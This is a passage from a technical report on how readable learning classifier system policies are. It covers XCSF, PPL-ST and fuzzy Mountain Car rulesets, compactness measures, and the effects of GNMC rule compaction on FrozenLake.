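$$\hat Q(\text{Right}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.4 \times 0.55}{0.5 + 0.4} \approx 0.52$$

The agent goes right, even though the rule with the highest prediction proposes Up. A reader who saw the predictions but not the fitness values would probably guess wrong. Taking an unweighted average wouldn't help, since it gives 0.65 for Up and about 0.53 for Right. Rule 1 counts for little because its predictions have been less accurate than those of its competitors, which a reader can't tell from its condition or action.

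Suppose someone simplifies the ruleset by deleting rule 2. The estimate for Up rises to 0.90, and the agent now chooses Up, even though the deleted rule proposed Up.

Rule 2 is a forecast, roughly "if you go up from here, expect 0.40", and without it going up would look better. XCS and XCSF try to learn the value of every action, so many of their accurate rules are about moves the agent never makes. An action's appearance after THEN in such a rule doesn't mean that the agent will or should take it, so readers who treat the rules as advice will misunderstand much of the ruleset.

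An XCSF ruleset is still a faithful and open account of how the agent chooses an action. In the FrozenLake experiments, a prediction is a weighted sum of a constant and the two coordinates, so a rule consists of four bounds, an action, three prediction weights and a fitness. A person with the full printout could find the matching rules, compute their predictions, average them for each action and compare the averages. This might take a couple of minutes if only a few rules match. But the person couldn't learn the agent's behaviour by reading one rule at a time.

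A printed ruleset also goes out of date if the system is still learning. Heider (2025), in *Disentangling the Model Selection Tasks for Improved Explainability*, notes that overlapping XCS rules usually match different sets of inputs and so update at different rates. The same rules can therefore combine differently for the same input later in training.

### PPL-ST: the strongest rule

The other system from Bishop and colleagues, PPL-ST, uses the idea of rule strength from SAMUEL. Each rule has a payoff prediction, computed from the coordinates as in XCSF, and an estimate of how much the actual payoffs vary around it. Its strength in state $s$ is

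$$\text{strength}(s) = p(s) - \sqrt{v}$$

where $v$ is the variance. Each action gets the strength of its strongest matching rule, and the agent takes the action with the highest strength. Bishop and colleagues call this a "double max". In effect, the strongest matching rule decides alone.

Suppose one rule predicts 0.80 for Right with a variance of 0.09, and another predicts 0.60 for Down with a variance of 0.0025. Their strengths are

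$$0.80 - \sqrt{0.09} = 0.50 \qquad 0.60 - \sqrt{0.0025} = 0.55$$

so the agent goes down. Again, the visible part of the rules would mislead a reader, and so would the predictions on their own.

The preference for Down isn't obviously correct. PPL-ST scores a ruleset by its average return, and if both predictions are accurate, going right earns more on average. But PPL-ST updates the variance from the squared difference between prediction and payoff, so the variance rises when the ice is slippery and also when no weighted sum of the coordinates fits the payoffs in a rectangle well. In the second case, the prediction of 0.80 may be badly off in this cell, and some caution makes sense. A reader can't tell from the variance alone which case applies.

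In each generation, PPL-ST learns these numbers by running every ruleset through ten practice episodes before scoring it. After each episode, it works backward from the end and discounts the payoff by the number of steps remaining. A rule that fired early therefore gets a lower payoff value than one that fired just before the goal. SAMUEL's method didn't allow this difference.

Choosing the strongest rule makes a decision easier to explain than averaging does, because the decision comes from a single rule. The explanation "Down, because this rule reliably earns about 0.60 and no other matching rule is stronger" is complete and accurate, and deleting any of the losing rules would not change the decision. But the two procedures can choose different actions from the same rules. If the four rules from the XCSF example had equal variances, PPL-ST would choose Up, because rule 1 has the highest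 prediction.

### Fuzzy voting and the Mountain Car policy

The best example in favour of readable rules is Fuzzy MoCoCo, a Pittsburgh system that evolves rules with verbal conditions such as "position is Left" and stores no prediction or fitness in them. Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2021) describe it in *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies* and test it on Mountain Car.

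Mountain Car is a standard test problem in which a car has to get out of a valley. The engine is too weak to drive the car straight up the right-hand slope, so the car must first back up the left-hand slope to gather speed. The state consists of the car's position, from −1.2 to 0.5, and its velocity, from −0.07 to 0.07, where negative velocities are leftward. The only actions are pushing left and pushing right. Each time step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the car reaches the goal at 0.5 or after 200 steps. There is no discounting, so a return of −96 means the car got out in 96 steps.

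The best policy uses four words for position (Far Left, Left, Right and Far Right) and four for velocity (Very Low, Low, High and Very High). Each word stands for a *fuzzy set*, to which a value can belong to some degree between 0 and 1. A car between the valley floor and the right-hand slope might be 0.8 Left and 0.2 Right. In this policy, $m_k(x)$ in the general formula can therefore fall between 0 and 1, though it is otherwise always one or the other.

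The velocity labels describe signed velocity, not speed. Very Low means moving left at high speed, and a stationary car is partly Low and partly High.

Fuzzy MoCoCo evolves two populations, one of 300 sets of definitions for the words and one of 600 rulesets that use them. Neither can be used alone, so the system scores combinations of members from both. Each variable can have 2 to 5 words, which divides the state space into a grid of 4 to 25 regions. A ruleset assigns Left, Right or no action to each region. The system then merges regions with the same action into longer rules where it can.

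The search aims for high return and low complexity. The study measures complexity by counting the regions that contain an action. The search looks for policies that no other candidate beats on both aims, rather than combining the two into one score. A user can then see how much return each additional region adds.

Bishop and colleagues ran the system thirty times, for 50 generations each. Many of the policies they found had an action in only two regions, the minimum, and never got the car out. Returns improved as the number of regions rose to five, but not beyond that. They picked one policy from the group with five regions and four words per variable as the best, with an average return of −96.17.

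For comparison, they divided position and velocity into 1,000 steps each and ran value iteration on the result. This gave a nearly optimal policy with a return of −96. They had rounded that figure up to a whole number, so the difference of 0.17 shouldn't be taken too literally, but the evolved policy is clearly about as good as a policy for this task can be. It has three rules:

- **A:** If the position is Left and the velocity is Low, push left.
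- **B:** If the position is Far Left, Left or Far Right and the velocity is High, push right.
- **C:** If the position is Right and the velocity is Very High, push right.

Bishop and colleagues explain each rule. Rule A sends the car up the left-hand slope. Rule B pushes right when the car already has some rightward speed and is on the left-hand slope, in the valley or almost at the goal. Rule B excludes the steep lower part of the right-hand slope because the car wouldn't have enough momentum there to reach the goal. Rule C covers that part when the car is moving fast.

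This result supports the claim that people can read LCS policies. Around the valley floor, rules A and B amount to "push in the direction you are already moving", a strategy someone could remember and apply. The complete policy needs only eight more numbers, which give the positions of the fuzzy sets, while XCSF needs eight for a single rule.

### When two fuzzy rules disagree

The encoding never assigns two actions to one region, which rules out direct contradictions. But neighbouring fuzzy sets overlap, so a state can belong partly to two regions with different actions. The policy then holds a vote. Each rule has a *firing strength* $\tau_i$. To compute it, the system takes the highest degree among words joined by "or" and the lowest among parts joined by "and". The vote for action $a$ is

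$$g_a = \frac{\sum_{i \text{ proposing } a} \tau_i}{\sum_i \tau_i}$$

and the action with the larger share wins.

In an illustrative case, a car's position is 0.8 Left and 0.2 Right, and its velocity is 0.6 Low and 0.4 High. Rule A fires at 0.6, the lower of 0.8 and 0.6. Rule B's position part is 0.8, because the car is 0.8 Left and not at all Far Left or Far Right. Its velocity part is 0.4, so the rule fires at 0.4. Rule C doesn't fire, because the velocity isn't Very High to any degree. Left gets 60% of the vote and Right gets 40%, so the car pushes left. If the velocity were 0.4 Low and 0.6 High instead, the car would push right.

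Here the rules' wording gives a reader roughly the right idea, and the arithmetic only settles where the boundary lies. The wording isn't always such a good guide. If the same car moves right until its position is 0.3 Left and 0.7 Right, the position limits both rules, so A and B both fire at 0.3 and the vote is a tie.

Between the peaks of Left and Right, a tie occurs wherever the car's degree of Left is lower than its degrees of both Low and High. In this area of slow-moving states, the action depends on how the program handles ties, rather than on the rules or the voting formula. The ties follow from the definitions of the fuzzy sets, whatever their exact coordinates, but nobody would find them by reading the three rules.

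### States that no rule covers

Laid out as a grid, the Mountain Car policy looks like this:

| Velocity | Far Left | Left | Right | Far Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very Low | – | – | – | – |
| Low | – | push left | – | – |
| High | push right | push right | – | push right |
| Very High | – | – | push right | – |

Only 5 of the 16 regions contain an action, and no rule uses Very Low. The overlap between fuzzy sets fills some of the gaps, since a car whose velocity is partly Low and partly Very Low can still trigger rule A. But when the car is moving left at top speed, its velocity belongs entirely to Very Low. Every rule then has a firing strength of 0, so the voting formula divides zero by zero and the policy gives no action.

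The same thing happens at the centre of the region where the position is Right and the velocity is High, which Bishop and colleagues say rule B omits for lack of momentum. Their explanation makes sense as a reason not to push right. No rule makes the car push left there, though the explanation might lead a reader to expect it to. The region may be empty because pushing right would fail, or because the car never went there during scoring.

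Fuzzy MoCoCo scored every policy on the same 30 starting positions, all between −0.6 and −0.4, near the valley floor, and with zero velocity. A policy that reached an uncovered state got −200, the worst possible score. This policy got −96.17, so none of its 30 episodes can have reached such a state. Its score is based on 2,885 time steps in total. Specifying an action for states outside those episodes would have added complexity without improving the return, so the search favoured leaving those states uncovered.

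The policy is compact partly because Mountain Car has a simple solution and partly because the three rules don't cover the whole state space. The gaps don't matter if the car always starts near the bottom, since it then never reaches the uncovered states. But a reader who wants to know what would happen after a different start may not find the answer in the rules.

The FrozenLake experiments by Bishop and colleagues leave less room for gaps in the ruleset, because episodes start from every frozen cell and a missing action means a score of zero. The choice of starting states can affect the number of rules as much as the learning method does, so comparing rule counts across studies is risky.

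Other systems close the gaps in ways that a printout may not show. Many decision lists end with a default action for everything the earlier rules missed. SupRB, an LCS that Heider designed to predict numerical values, outputs the average of its training data when no rule matches. A default guarantees an output, but it can cover a large area that nobody has tested. For Mountain Car, adding the short line "otherwise push left" would assign an action to eleven regions.

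Compaction can remove every rule that covers a state. Bishop and Gallagher note that this may happen when a method simply deletes the rules with the least experience, and it is likely in states the agent rarely visits. Their own method goes through every combination of state and action and keeps at least one rule for each.

Siala and colleagues show that a single query to a logic solver is enough to check whether a set of ordinary rules leaves any valid input uncovered. Checking a fuzzy policy for such gaps would mean finding where all the firing strengths are zero, which requires the coordinates as well as the words. Schönberner and colleagues also describe work by Hiroki Shiraishi and others in which fuzzy rules can assign some of their support to "I don't know". That work was on classification, but an agent that reported such a state would be easier to trust than one that fell back on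 a default without notice.

### When one rule is enough

Siala and colleagues show when a reader can rely on a single rule. They say two rules *overlap negatively* if some valid input matches both and the rules give different outputs. If a rule fires and has no negative overlap with any other rule, its condition guarantees the output. They prove this for conditions that require features to have particular values, and the same reasoning works for intervals. If, in addition, no two rules in the ruleset overlap negatively and the rule contains nothing redundant, its condition is also a minimal explanation, which a person can read directly from the rule.

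The two FrozenLake rules from the beginning of the report, one for the top two rows without the last column and one for the last column, meet this condition. Decision trees always avoid negative overlap because each input follows a single path, but rulesets often don't. Siala and colleagues tested two existing tools for learning rules from data, Orange and Boomer. Among pairs of rules with different outputs, about half overlapped in Orange's rulesets and 99% in Boomer's. Boomer's figure isn't surprising, since it is designed to combine many overlapping rules for accuracy, but that doesn't explain Orange's.

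These numbers may exaggerate the practical problem, because the check counts every logically possible input, including combinations that might never occur. Also, neither tool is an LCS or learns policies. Still, short rules are generally likely to overlap. For example, a rule about speed and a rule about distance will both match some situation unless the two quantities are related. Orange's rules had only about two conditions each. *RuleMatrix* notes that mutually exclusive rules avoid conflicts, but each rule is usually much more complex. Shortening the rules can therefore make each one easier to read but less reliable on its own.

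Overlap is also less harmful when the overlapping rules nearly agree. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) argues that ordering and weighting make a rule's meaning depend on things outside it, and proposes a classification method meant to avoid this. One of its tests uses a randomly chosen matching rule whenever several apply. If accuracy barely drops, readers can interpret each rule separately without going far wrong. The study reports that overlapping rules in its own models give mostly compatible predictions.

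The same test would work for policies. Whenever rules conflict, the agent could follow a randomly chosen matching rule, and the drop in return would show how much the policy depends on its method of resolving conflicts. XCSF would almost certainly do badly, because it has rules for all four actions in each cell, including actions that lead into holes.

The procedures therefore differ considerably in what a reader needs, besides the rule itself, to know what the agent will do. In an ordered list, the first rule can be understood alone and each later rule only together with those above it, but the reader needs no additional numbers. A rule in the Mountain Car policy is reliable near the centre of its regions and less so toward the edges, where the reader also needs the fuzzy sets and the other rules. In PPL-ST, a rule describes the agent's behaviour only where it is the strongest, and finding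 out where that is requires the predictions and variances of every rule that overlaps with it. XCSF is the furthest from the ideal of individually understandable rules, because its rules are forecasts and only the whole set, with predictions and fitness values, determines what the agent does.

### Showing only the matching rules

Defenders of LCSs can reply that understanding one decision doesn't require reading the whole ruleset. In the general formula, a rule that doesn't match is multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the output. *How to Design an LCS to Create Explainable AI Models* (Heider, 2025) reports interviews with people who would work with such a system at a plastics factory. They considered an explanation of the matching rules sufficient in most situations, and ideally wanted fewer than three such rules.

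This reply is correct for a single decision if the display includes the numbers. In the XCSF example, four rules with their predictions and fitness values are enough to check that the agent should go right, even if the population contains two thousand others. For an ordered list, the reader needs only the rule that fired and confirmation that no earlier rule matched, which a program can check.

A designer can limit how many matching rules contribute to the output. Heider's thesis tests this on four datasets, using only the best one to five matching rules for each prediction. Heider reports that such limits reduce accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but that the loss is often acceptable in practice. As with compaction, the limit has to apply to the prediction itself, not just to the rules displayed.

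However, the matching rules explain the agent's action only in its current state. In the XCSF example, if rule 2 doesn't match in the next cell but the others still do, the agent will go up from there instead of right.

In Heider's interviews, machine operators preferred short sentences and examples about the current situation, while process engineers asked for explanations of the entire ruleset. An operator watching the Mountain Car policy would see at most three rules at a time and could follow each push. An engineer who wanted to know whether the car could safely start somewhere else would have to look at the regions that no rule covers, where the display of matching rules would be blank.

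## Rule count, rule length and other measures of compactness

LCS researchers measure a ruleset's compactness in several ways and use it as a proxy for how well people would understand the policy. The measures count different things, so which of two rulesets is smaller can depend on the measure.

### What each measure counts

The most common measure is the number of rules. XCS has two such counts, because its genetic algorithm often produces a rule that the population already contains. XCS stores the rule once and raises its *numerosity*, the number of copies it stands for. Bishop and Gallagher call the distinct rules *macroclassifiers* and the copies *microclassifiers*. A population of three distinct rules with numerosities of 50, 30 and 20 has three macroclassifiers and 100 microclassifiers. XCS's population limit, which Bishop and Gallagher set at 5,000, applies to microclassifiers. For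 interpretability, the number of macroclassifiers is what matters, because a person only has to read each distinct rule once.

A rule's numerosity can include rules that weren't exact copies of it. When a new rule's condition lies entirely inside its parent's, the system can discard the new rule and add one to the parent's numerosity (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2022, *Investigating the Impact of Independent Rule Fitnesses in a Learning Classifier System*).

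A rule's *length* is the number of conditions in it. Here a condition restricts one feature of the state, such as 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, and a feature that the rule ignores adds nothing. Researchers can report the average or maximum length as a stand-in for how much a reader has to keep in mind when applying a single rule. The total number of conditions across all the rules is closer to the amount of text someone has to read. Kliegr (2017) measures model size this way for rules that classify data.

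One can also measure how much rules overlap by counting the rules that match each state and averaging over all states. In their FrozenLake study, Bishop and colleagues count only the matching rules that propose the action the agent will take, which form the *best action set*, and call this number the set's density. They chose this narrower measure because XCS learns about every action, so it would have more matching rules than a Pittsburgh system by design. A high density indicates that many rules propose the same action in the same state.

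The *best action map* consists of all the rules that belong to the best action set of at least one state. Its size is meant to show how many rules are needed to express the policy, without XCS's predictions for actions the agent never takes. This measure makes XCS look somewhat more compact than it is. In the earlier XCSF example, four rules matched and two of them supported the agent's choice to go right, so the density was 2. But a reader checking that choice also needs the other two rules, because XCSF compares the estimates for both actions.

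The last measure comes from the Mountain Car study, where Bishop and colleagues define the complexity of a fuzzy ruleset as

$$\text{complexity} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{j=1}^{d} l_{ij}$$

Here $n$ is the number of rules, $d$ is the number of features, and $l_{ij}$ is how many values (words such as "Left" or "High") rule $i$ allows for feature $j$. If two features each have three possible words, a rule that allows two words for the first and any word for the second contributes 2 × 3 = 6. This is the number of separate decisions, or "decision points", in the rule. The three Mountain Car rules contribute 1, 3 and 1, for a total of 5.

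A rule that ignores a feature allows all its values, so ignoring a feature makes a rule shorter but raises this count. If no rules overlap, the total is the number of regions the ruleset covers, however the rules describe them. With four words per feature, the policy "always push right" therefore has a complexity of 4 × 4 = 16, over three times that of the Mountain Car policy, although no policy could be easier to understand. The formula is a reasonable measure of how much of the state space a policy covers, but a questionable measure of how hard the policy is to read.

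### Two rulesets for one policy

Here is a small made-up grid in the style of FrozenLake, with ice that isn't slippery and the goal in the top right corner:

```
FFFFG
HFHFF
FFFFF
FFFFF
```

One optimal policy is to go up when there is a clear path straight up to the top row, and otherwise to go right. Two ordered lists that encode it are:

> **Ruleset A**
> 1. IF x = 1 AND 1 ≤ y ≤ 3 THEN Up
> 2. IF 3 ≤ x ≤ 4 AND 1 ≤ y ≤ 3 THEN Up
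> 3. Otherwise Right

> **Ruleset B**
> 1. IF y = 0 THEN Right
> 2. IF x = 0 THEN Right
> 3. IF x = 2 THEN Right
> 4. Otherwise Up

They choose the same action in all 17 frozen cells. The last rule in each list has no conditions, so it matches every cell. Neither list contains copies. The measures come out as follows:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 3 | 4 |
| Average conditions per rule | 1.33 | 0.75 |
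| Conditions in the longest rule | 2 | 1 |
| Total conditions | 4 | 3 |
| Average rules matching a cell | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| Average density of the best action sets | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Rules in the best action map | 3 | 4 |
| Fuzzy complexity formula | 29 | 33 |

The formula gives 3 + 6 + 20 = 29 for A and 5 + 4 + 4 + 20 = 33 for B. The 20 in each sum comes from the final rule, which allows all five columns and all four rows.

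A is smaller by number of rules, overlap, best action map and the fuzzy formula, while B has shorter rules and fewer conditions in total. A researcher could therefore cite a standard measure to call either one more compact.

It isn't obvious which list a person would find easier. List B has one more rule, but each of its first three rules has an evident reason. The top row leads to the goal, and columns 0 and 2 each have a hole in the way. List A describes the cells left over, and a reader has to look at the map to see why they belong together. The differences here are tiny, and most people would cope with either list.

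### From fewer rules to more interpretable

When Bishop and colleagues compare PPL-ST with XCS, they look at the 8 grid with a slip probability of 0.3. PPL-ST's best action map has far fewer rules there, and its best action sets are less dense. They conclude that its maps are "much more parsimonious than those of XCS, enabling interpretability". Written out, the inference is roughly:

1. PPL-ST's best action map has fewer rules than that of XCS, and they overlap less.
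2. So PPL-ST expresses its policy more parsimoniously.
3. So PPL-ST's policy is more interpretable.

The second step only restates the first, since "parsimonious" here means having few rules with little overlap. The third step depends on the unstated premise that people understand the smaller of two such rulesets better. The study had no human participants, so it offers no evidence for or against that premise.

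Testing the premise requires a definition of understanding that doesn't mention size. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) call one model more *comprehensible* than another for a given task if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases drawn at random from that task. This definition is close to simulatability. For FrozenLake, the premise then implies that people given PPL-ST's rules will make fewer mistakes in predicting the agent's next move than people given XCS's.

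Researchers in neighbouring fields have long doubted that a model's size is a good measure of its comprehensibility. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite Michael Pazzani, who complained in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only thing that matters. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) observe that most algorithms for learning comprehensible classifiers search for small models because comprehensibility itself is ill-defined. They add that, according to several surveys, simple complexity measures correspond poorly to how comprehensible classification trees are.

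### Ways that size can mislead

A rule count does not measure how complex each rule is. Any neural network can be written as one rule: IF anything THEN do what the network outputs. Some real systems also have complex rules, though less extreme ones. Schönberner and colleagues describe X-KAN, which has a "remarkably compact ruleset" in which every rule contains a small neural network, and Fuzzy-UCSv, in which a single rule can cover several disconnected regions.

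Ordinary rules can also be long. Heider and colleagues define a solution's complexity as its number of rules, and they print a sample rule from a model that predicts the strength of concrete. The rule contains 25 numbers, because it has eight intervals with two bounds each, eight coefficients and an intercept. The model has 23 such rules, so its complexity is 23, but a full printout would contain 575 numbers, plus the values that determine each rule's weight.

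Rules can also become simpler because the features become more complex. Suppose the agent in the small grid has a new yes/no feature, "the way up is clear", which is true when the agent is below the top row and has no hole above it in its column. The policy then needs only two rules and one condition: IF the way up is clear THEN Up, otherwise Right. This change helps because a reader can understand the feature. It would not help if the feature were a weighted sum of sensor readings, for example. Heider and colleagues warn that conditions on such combined features are harder to understand than conditions on the readings themselves.

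Compactness is best compared only between rulesets with the same features and the same kind of rule. PPL-ST and XCS largely meet this condition. Both use rectangles and linear predictions over the same two coordinates, so a reader needs the same number of values per rule to work out an action. Bishop and colleagues gave PPL-ST and PPL-DL the same number of rules, but PPL-DL's rules have no prediction weights or variances, so comparing those two systems by rule count would be much less fair.

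Even with the same kind of rule, a count from a small task may not carry over to a larger one, because each rule needs an interval for every feature, as Bishop and colleagues concede. Each interval has two bounds, so $n$ rules over $d$ features have $2nd$ bounds. A set of 21 rules has 84 bounds with two coordinates and would have 252 with SAMUEL's six sensors.

Many of the intervals may not matter, however. A printout can omit any interval that covers a feature's whole range, which reduces the total number of conditions. Heider and colleagues note that the concrete rule matches most of the available data for five of its eight features, but only one of those five intervals covers the full range. That interval can be omitted without changing the rule, but omitting the other four, which would shorten the rule by half, would misreport when it applies.

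Overlap is another thing that a rule count misses. The small grid has a third encoding:

> **Ruleset C**
> 1. IF x = 2 THEN Right
> 2. IF 1 ≤ x ≤ 4 AND 1 ≤ y ≤ 3 THEN Up
> 3. Otherwise Right

C has three rules and three conditions, so it equals the better of A and B on both measures. But its second rule is wrong about column 2 when read without the first. In A and B, every rule except the last is right about all the frozen cells it matches. In C, an earlier rule covers the cells where a broad rule is wrong, which keeps C small but makes its rules harder to read separately.

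In Heider and colleagues' interviews at the plastics factory, the head of the data lab made the related point that many dissimilar rules are more acceptable than rules with a lot of overlap. Bishop and colleagues usefully report a measure of overlap alongside the number of rules. Their measure, the density of the best action sets, only partly addresses the problem in C because it counts rules that agree with each other. A reader of C goes wrong because two rules disagree, and detecting that would require counting the matching rules that propose a different action.

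A short rule can also be hard to make sense of. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish *syntactic* interpretability, whether a person can take in and apply the model, from *epistemic* interpretability, whether the model fits what that person already knows. In their example, anyone could apply a model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered ones, but the model makes no sense. They also describe *pragmatic* interpretability, whether the model serves its purpose. "Tomorrow will be about as warm as today" is short and agrees with experience, but few people would accept it as an explanation of a weather forecast. Size is somewhat related to syntactic interpretability but hardly related to the other two kinds.

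People choose the features before the LCS starts, but two rulesets can still differ in how familiar their features are, because they needn't use the same ones. A search that penalises long rules may prefer one condition on an unfamiliar feature to three conditions on familiar ones. This doesn't happen on FrozenLake, where the only features are the coordinates.

The value of a small ruleset also depends on who is reading it and why. Leblanc and Germain (2023), in *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, argue against assigning a fixed degree of interpretability to a model, and the factory interviews support this view. For a problem involving the pressure in a plastics extruder, the interviewees thought that process engineers, who often analyse the whole model, should get no more than 15 to 20 rules. They thought operators could accept a model of any size as long as few rules matched at once,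 and one interviewee put the limit at four. These are the views of four people, none of whom was working as an operator at the time, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

The factory interviewees' comments suggest that readers differ in which of two rulesets they prefer, as well as in how large a ruleset they can handle. If one ruleset has 200 rules, of which at most two match at any one time, and another has 20 rules, of which eight usually match, the engineer should prefer the second and the operator the first. No single measure of size can rank the two rulesets correctly for both readers, but a table that reports total rules and matching rules separately could show each reader the relevant number.

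A measure can become less informative when a search minimises it. Minimising the number of rules encourages complicated rules, and minimising the fuzzy formula encourages gaps like those in the Mountain Car policy. So a low value from such a search is weaker evidence of readability than the same value for a ruleset that nobody had tried to shrink.

PPL-ST avoids most of this problem because Bishop and colleagues fix the number of rules in advance and score each ruleset only on its return. Making rules obscure or leaving gaps therefore does not improve a ruleset's score. When a search does minimise size, researchers can reduce the problem by also reporting a measure that the search did not optimise.

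### What size is good for

Despite these objections, size is still worth measuring because a program can compute it instantly and everyone who uses the same definition gets the same answer. In the Mountain Car study, each run scored about 90,000 candidate rulesets, too many for human readers to rate. An evolutionary search that is supposed to favour readable policies needs some automatic measure, and size is the obvious candidate.

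Researchers can also use size to compare many runs of the same system, or different systems that use the same kind of rule. However, Schönberner and colleagues point out that models with the same number of rules and similar errors may have quite different conditions, and they describe a newer metric by David Pätzel and others that addresses this. Size also doesn't allow comparisons between different kinds of model. Bibal (2016) suggests in *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning* that a very simple support vector machine, a classifier usually treated as a black box, may be more interpretable than a very complex decision tree. A rule count can't test this because a support vector machine has no rules.

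A very large ruleset is strong evidence that people can't understand the policy by reading all of it, although they may still be able to follow single decisions. If a person needs ten seconds to read a rule, 20 rules take a little over three minutes and 2,000 take five and a half hours. By then, nobody will remember the first few hundred rules well enough to work out how they interact with the rest. A small ruleset is much weaker evidence that people can understand the policy, because any of the problems above might remain.

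This asymmetry is fairly favorable to the inference that Bishop and colleagues draw. In their example, the best action maps of PPL-ST and XCS differ in size by a factor of more than ten, but use the same features and nearly the same form of rule. People would be unlikely to find the larger one easier to understand. The inference would be much weaker for 18 rules against 25, or for rulesets of different forms.

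There is no formula for deciding when a rule set is small enough. On the related measure of how general the rules are, Heider assumes that a model is usually easier to explain if its rules ignore some features than if it has many overlapping rules that each cover a small area. But for a task whose solution is unknown, Heider writes, "we can not set a threshold or precise ranking of rules". The remark is about generality and overlap, but it seems to apply equally to the number of rules, since nobody knows in advance how many a new task requires. Heider does give figures for the factory as a whole, ideally about 30 rules and up to 100 for most purposes, which came from the interviews with people who would work with the system.

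## How small rulesets are obtained, and at what cost

XCS tends to finish training with hundreds or thousands of distinct rules, while the factory interviewees wanted at most 15 to 20 for someone who studies the whole model. Researchers can keep the number down during training, trim the ruleset afterwards, or use a system that limits its size from the start. Each method has a drawback, usually a lower return or a lot of extra training.

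### Why Michigan systems grow large

XCS evaluates each rule separately, so a rule's fitness includes no penalty for the length of the ruleset. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022) note in *Separating Rule Discovery and Global Solution Composition in a Learning Classifier System* that Michigan systems learn better with more rules than the solution needs. XCS is also designed to learn rules for every action in every state, including bad actions, and its genetic algorithm keeps adding rules until training stops. Bishop and Gallagher point out that the final population therefore often includes rules that haven't had time to form accurate predictions.

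The only firm limit is the maximum population size, which the user sets. Heider and colleagues trained XCSF to predict numerical values in four datasets and let an automatic search choose its settings, including a generous population limit. The final populations were at or near that limit. XCSF kept creating rules for inputs that too few rules matched, then deleted others to make room. It had typically added the rules in the final population late in training, long after its error had stopped changing much. The rules someone reads in such a population would therefore depend largely on when training stopped.

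XCS has a built-in remedy, *subsumption*, in which a parent rule absorbs a new rule that matches only states the parent already matches. The parent must propose the same action, be accurate and have been updated enough times (Bishop and Gallagher set the threshold at 50 updates). In FrozenLake, the rule "go right in the top two rows, except in the last column" could absorb a new rule for going right in three cells of the top row.

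Subsumption works only when one rule completely contains the other. A rule for columns 0 to 4 and a rule for columns 2 to 6 may share most of their cells and specify the same action, but neither can absorb the other. The parent rule also has to survive long enough to gain experience before it can absorb another rule. Heider and colleagues used subsumption, but they think the constant creation and deletion of rules made it useless.

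### Compaction after training

Stewart Wilson demonstrated compaction in 2001 on a breast cancer dataset, and others refined it over the next two decades, almost always for supervised learning.

The simplest method is to delete rules that have never been used. Heider and colleagues removed every XCSF rule that had never matched an example, which shortened the populations by only about 10%. The reduction was larger in *EVOTER* (2022), where deleting the rules that never fired on 300 medical samples cut a set of more than 40 rules to 29. *EVOTER* calls the shorter set functionally equivalent to the original, which is true for those 300 samples, but a deleted rule might have fired on a new patient.

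Bishop and Gallagher designed a more careful method for reinforcement learning, Greedy Niche Mass Compaction (GNMC). It needs a *mass function*, which gives each rule a number for its quality, and a removal factor $\rho$ between 0 and just under 1. It works as follows:

1. Take one combination of a state and an action, and collect its action set.
2. Compute the mass of each rule in the set and sort the rules from heaviest to lightest.
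3. Multiply the total mass by $1 - \rho$ to get a target.
4. Go down the list, marking rules to keep, until their combined mass reaches the target.
5. Do the same for every other combination of state and action, then delete all the rules that never got a mark.

In the earlier XCSF example, rules 1 and 2 proposed Up and had fitness values of 0.1 and 0.8, while rules 3 and 4 proposed Right and had values of 0.5 and 0.4. Let mass be fitness and $\rho$ be 0.5. Each action set has a total mass of 0.9, so its target is 0.45. Rule 2 alone reaches the target for Up, and rule 3 alone reaches it for Right. Rules 1 and 4 are removed unless they are needed for another cell. The estimate falls from 0.46 to 0.40 for Up and from 0.52 to 0.50 for Right, so the agent still goes right.

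Bishop and Gallagher also tried a deliberately bad mass function, the reciprocal of fitness. In the same example, this would keep rules 1 and 4, which predict 0.90 for Up and 0.55 for Right, and the agent would now go up. The choice of mass function can therefore change the agent's action. A third function, adapted from earlier work on classification, multiplies fitness by numerosity and by the share of the input space that the rule covers.

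At the highest setting tested, $\rho = 0.99$, the heaviest rule alone is enough in any action set of up to 100 rules, because it must hold at least 1% of the mass. The 8 grid has 53 × 4 = 212 combinations of cell and action, so if no action set has more than 100 rules, the compacted ruleset has at most 212. The actual number should be lower, since one wide rule can be the heaviest in many cells.

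The method has to go through every state, which is easy on a grid and impossible in a task like SAMUEL's missile problem. Bishop and Gallagher suggest extending it to continuous states as future work.

### What compaction did to XCSF's policies

Bishop and Gallagher applied GNMC to the thirty XCSF systems they had trained on each version of the 8 grid. Training took 400,000 time steps without slipping and 800,000 with a slip probability of 0.1. They measured value error and policy accuracy before and after compaction. *Value error* is the average difference between XCSF's estimates and the true values of $Q^*$ over all 212 combinations. *Policy accuracy* is the share of the 53 cells in which XCSF chooses an optimal action.

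On non-slippery ice, compaction with either of the sensible mass functions substantially reduced the number of distinct rules. Policy accuracy stayed close to 1 at every value of $\rho$, and value error fell very slightly, which makes sense if the deleted rules were mostly half-trained and had been skewing the averages. On slippery ice, the effect on value error was similar, but policy accuracy fell slightly as $\rho$ increased. The bad mass function made both measures steadily worse, with and without slipping.

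A small drop in policy accuracy may or may not affect how well an agent performs, so Bishop and Gallagher also ran the slippery-ice systems on the task and recorded the average number of steps in successful episodes. Each agent started in the top left corner and had 150 episodes in which to reach the goal 100 times. The minimum possible is 14 steps. Before compaction, most systems averaged about 15.4, but five of the thirty took many more.

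After compaction by fitness at $\rho = 0.99$, the average changed by less than one step in 23 of the 30 runs. Some of the others changed a lot. Here are five of the runs:

| Run | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean steps before | Mean steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 15.38 | 15.38 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 15.43 | 33.25 |
| 22 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.38 | 32.79 |
| 24 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 32.91 | 15.33 |
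| 3 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 32.36 | fewer than 100 successes |

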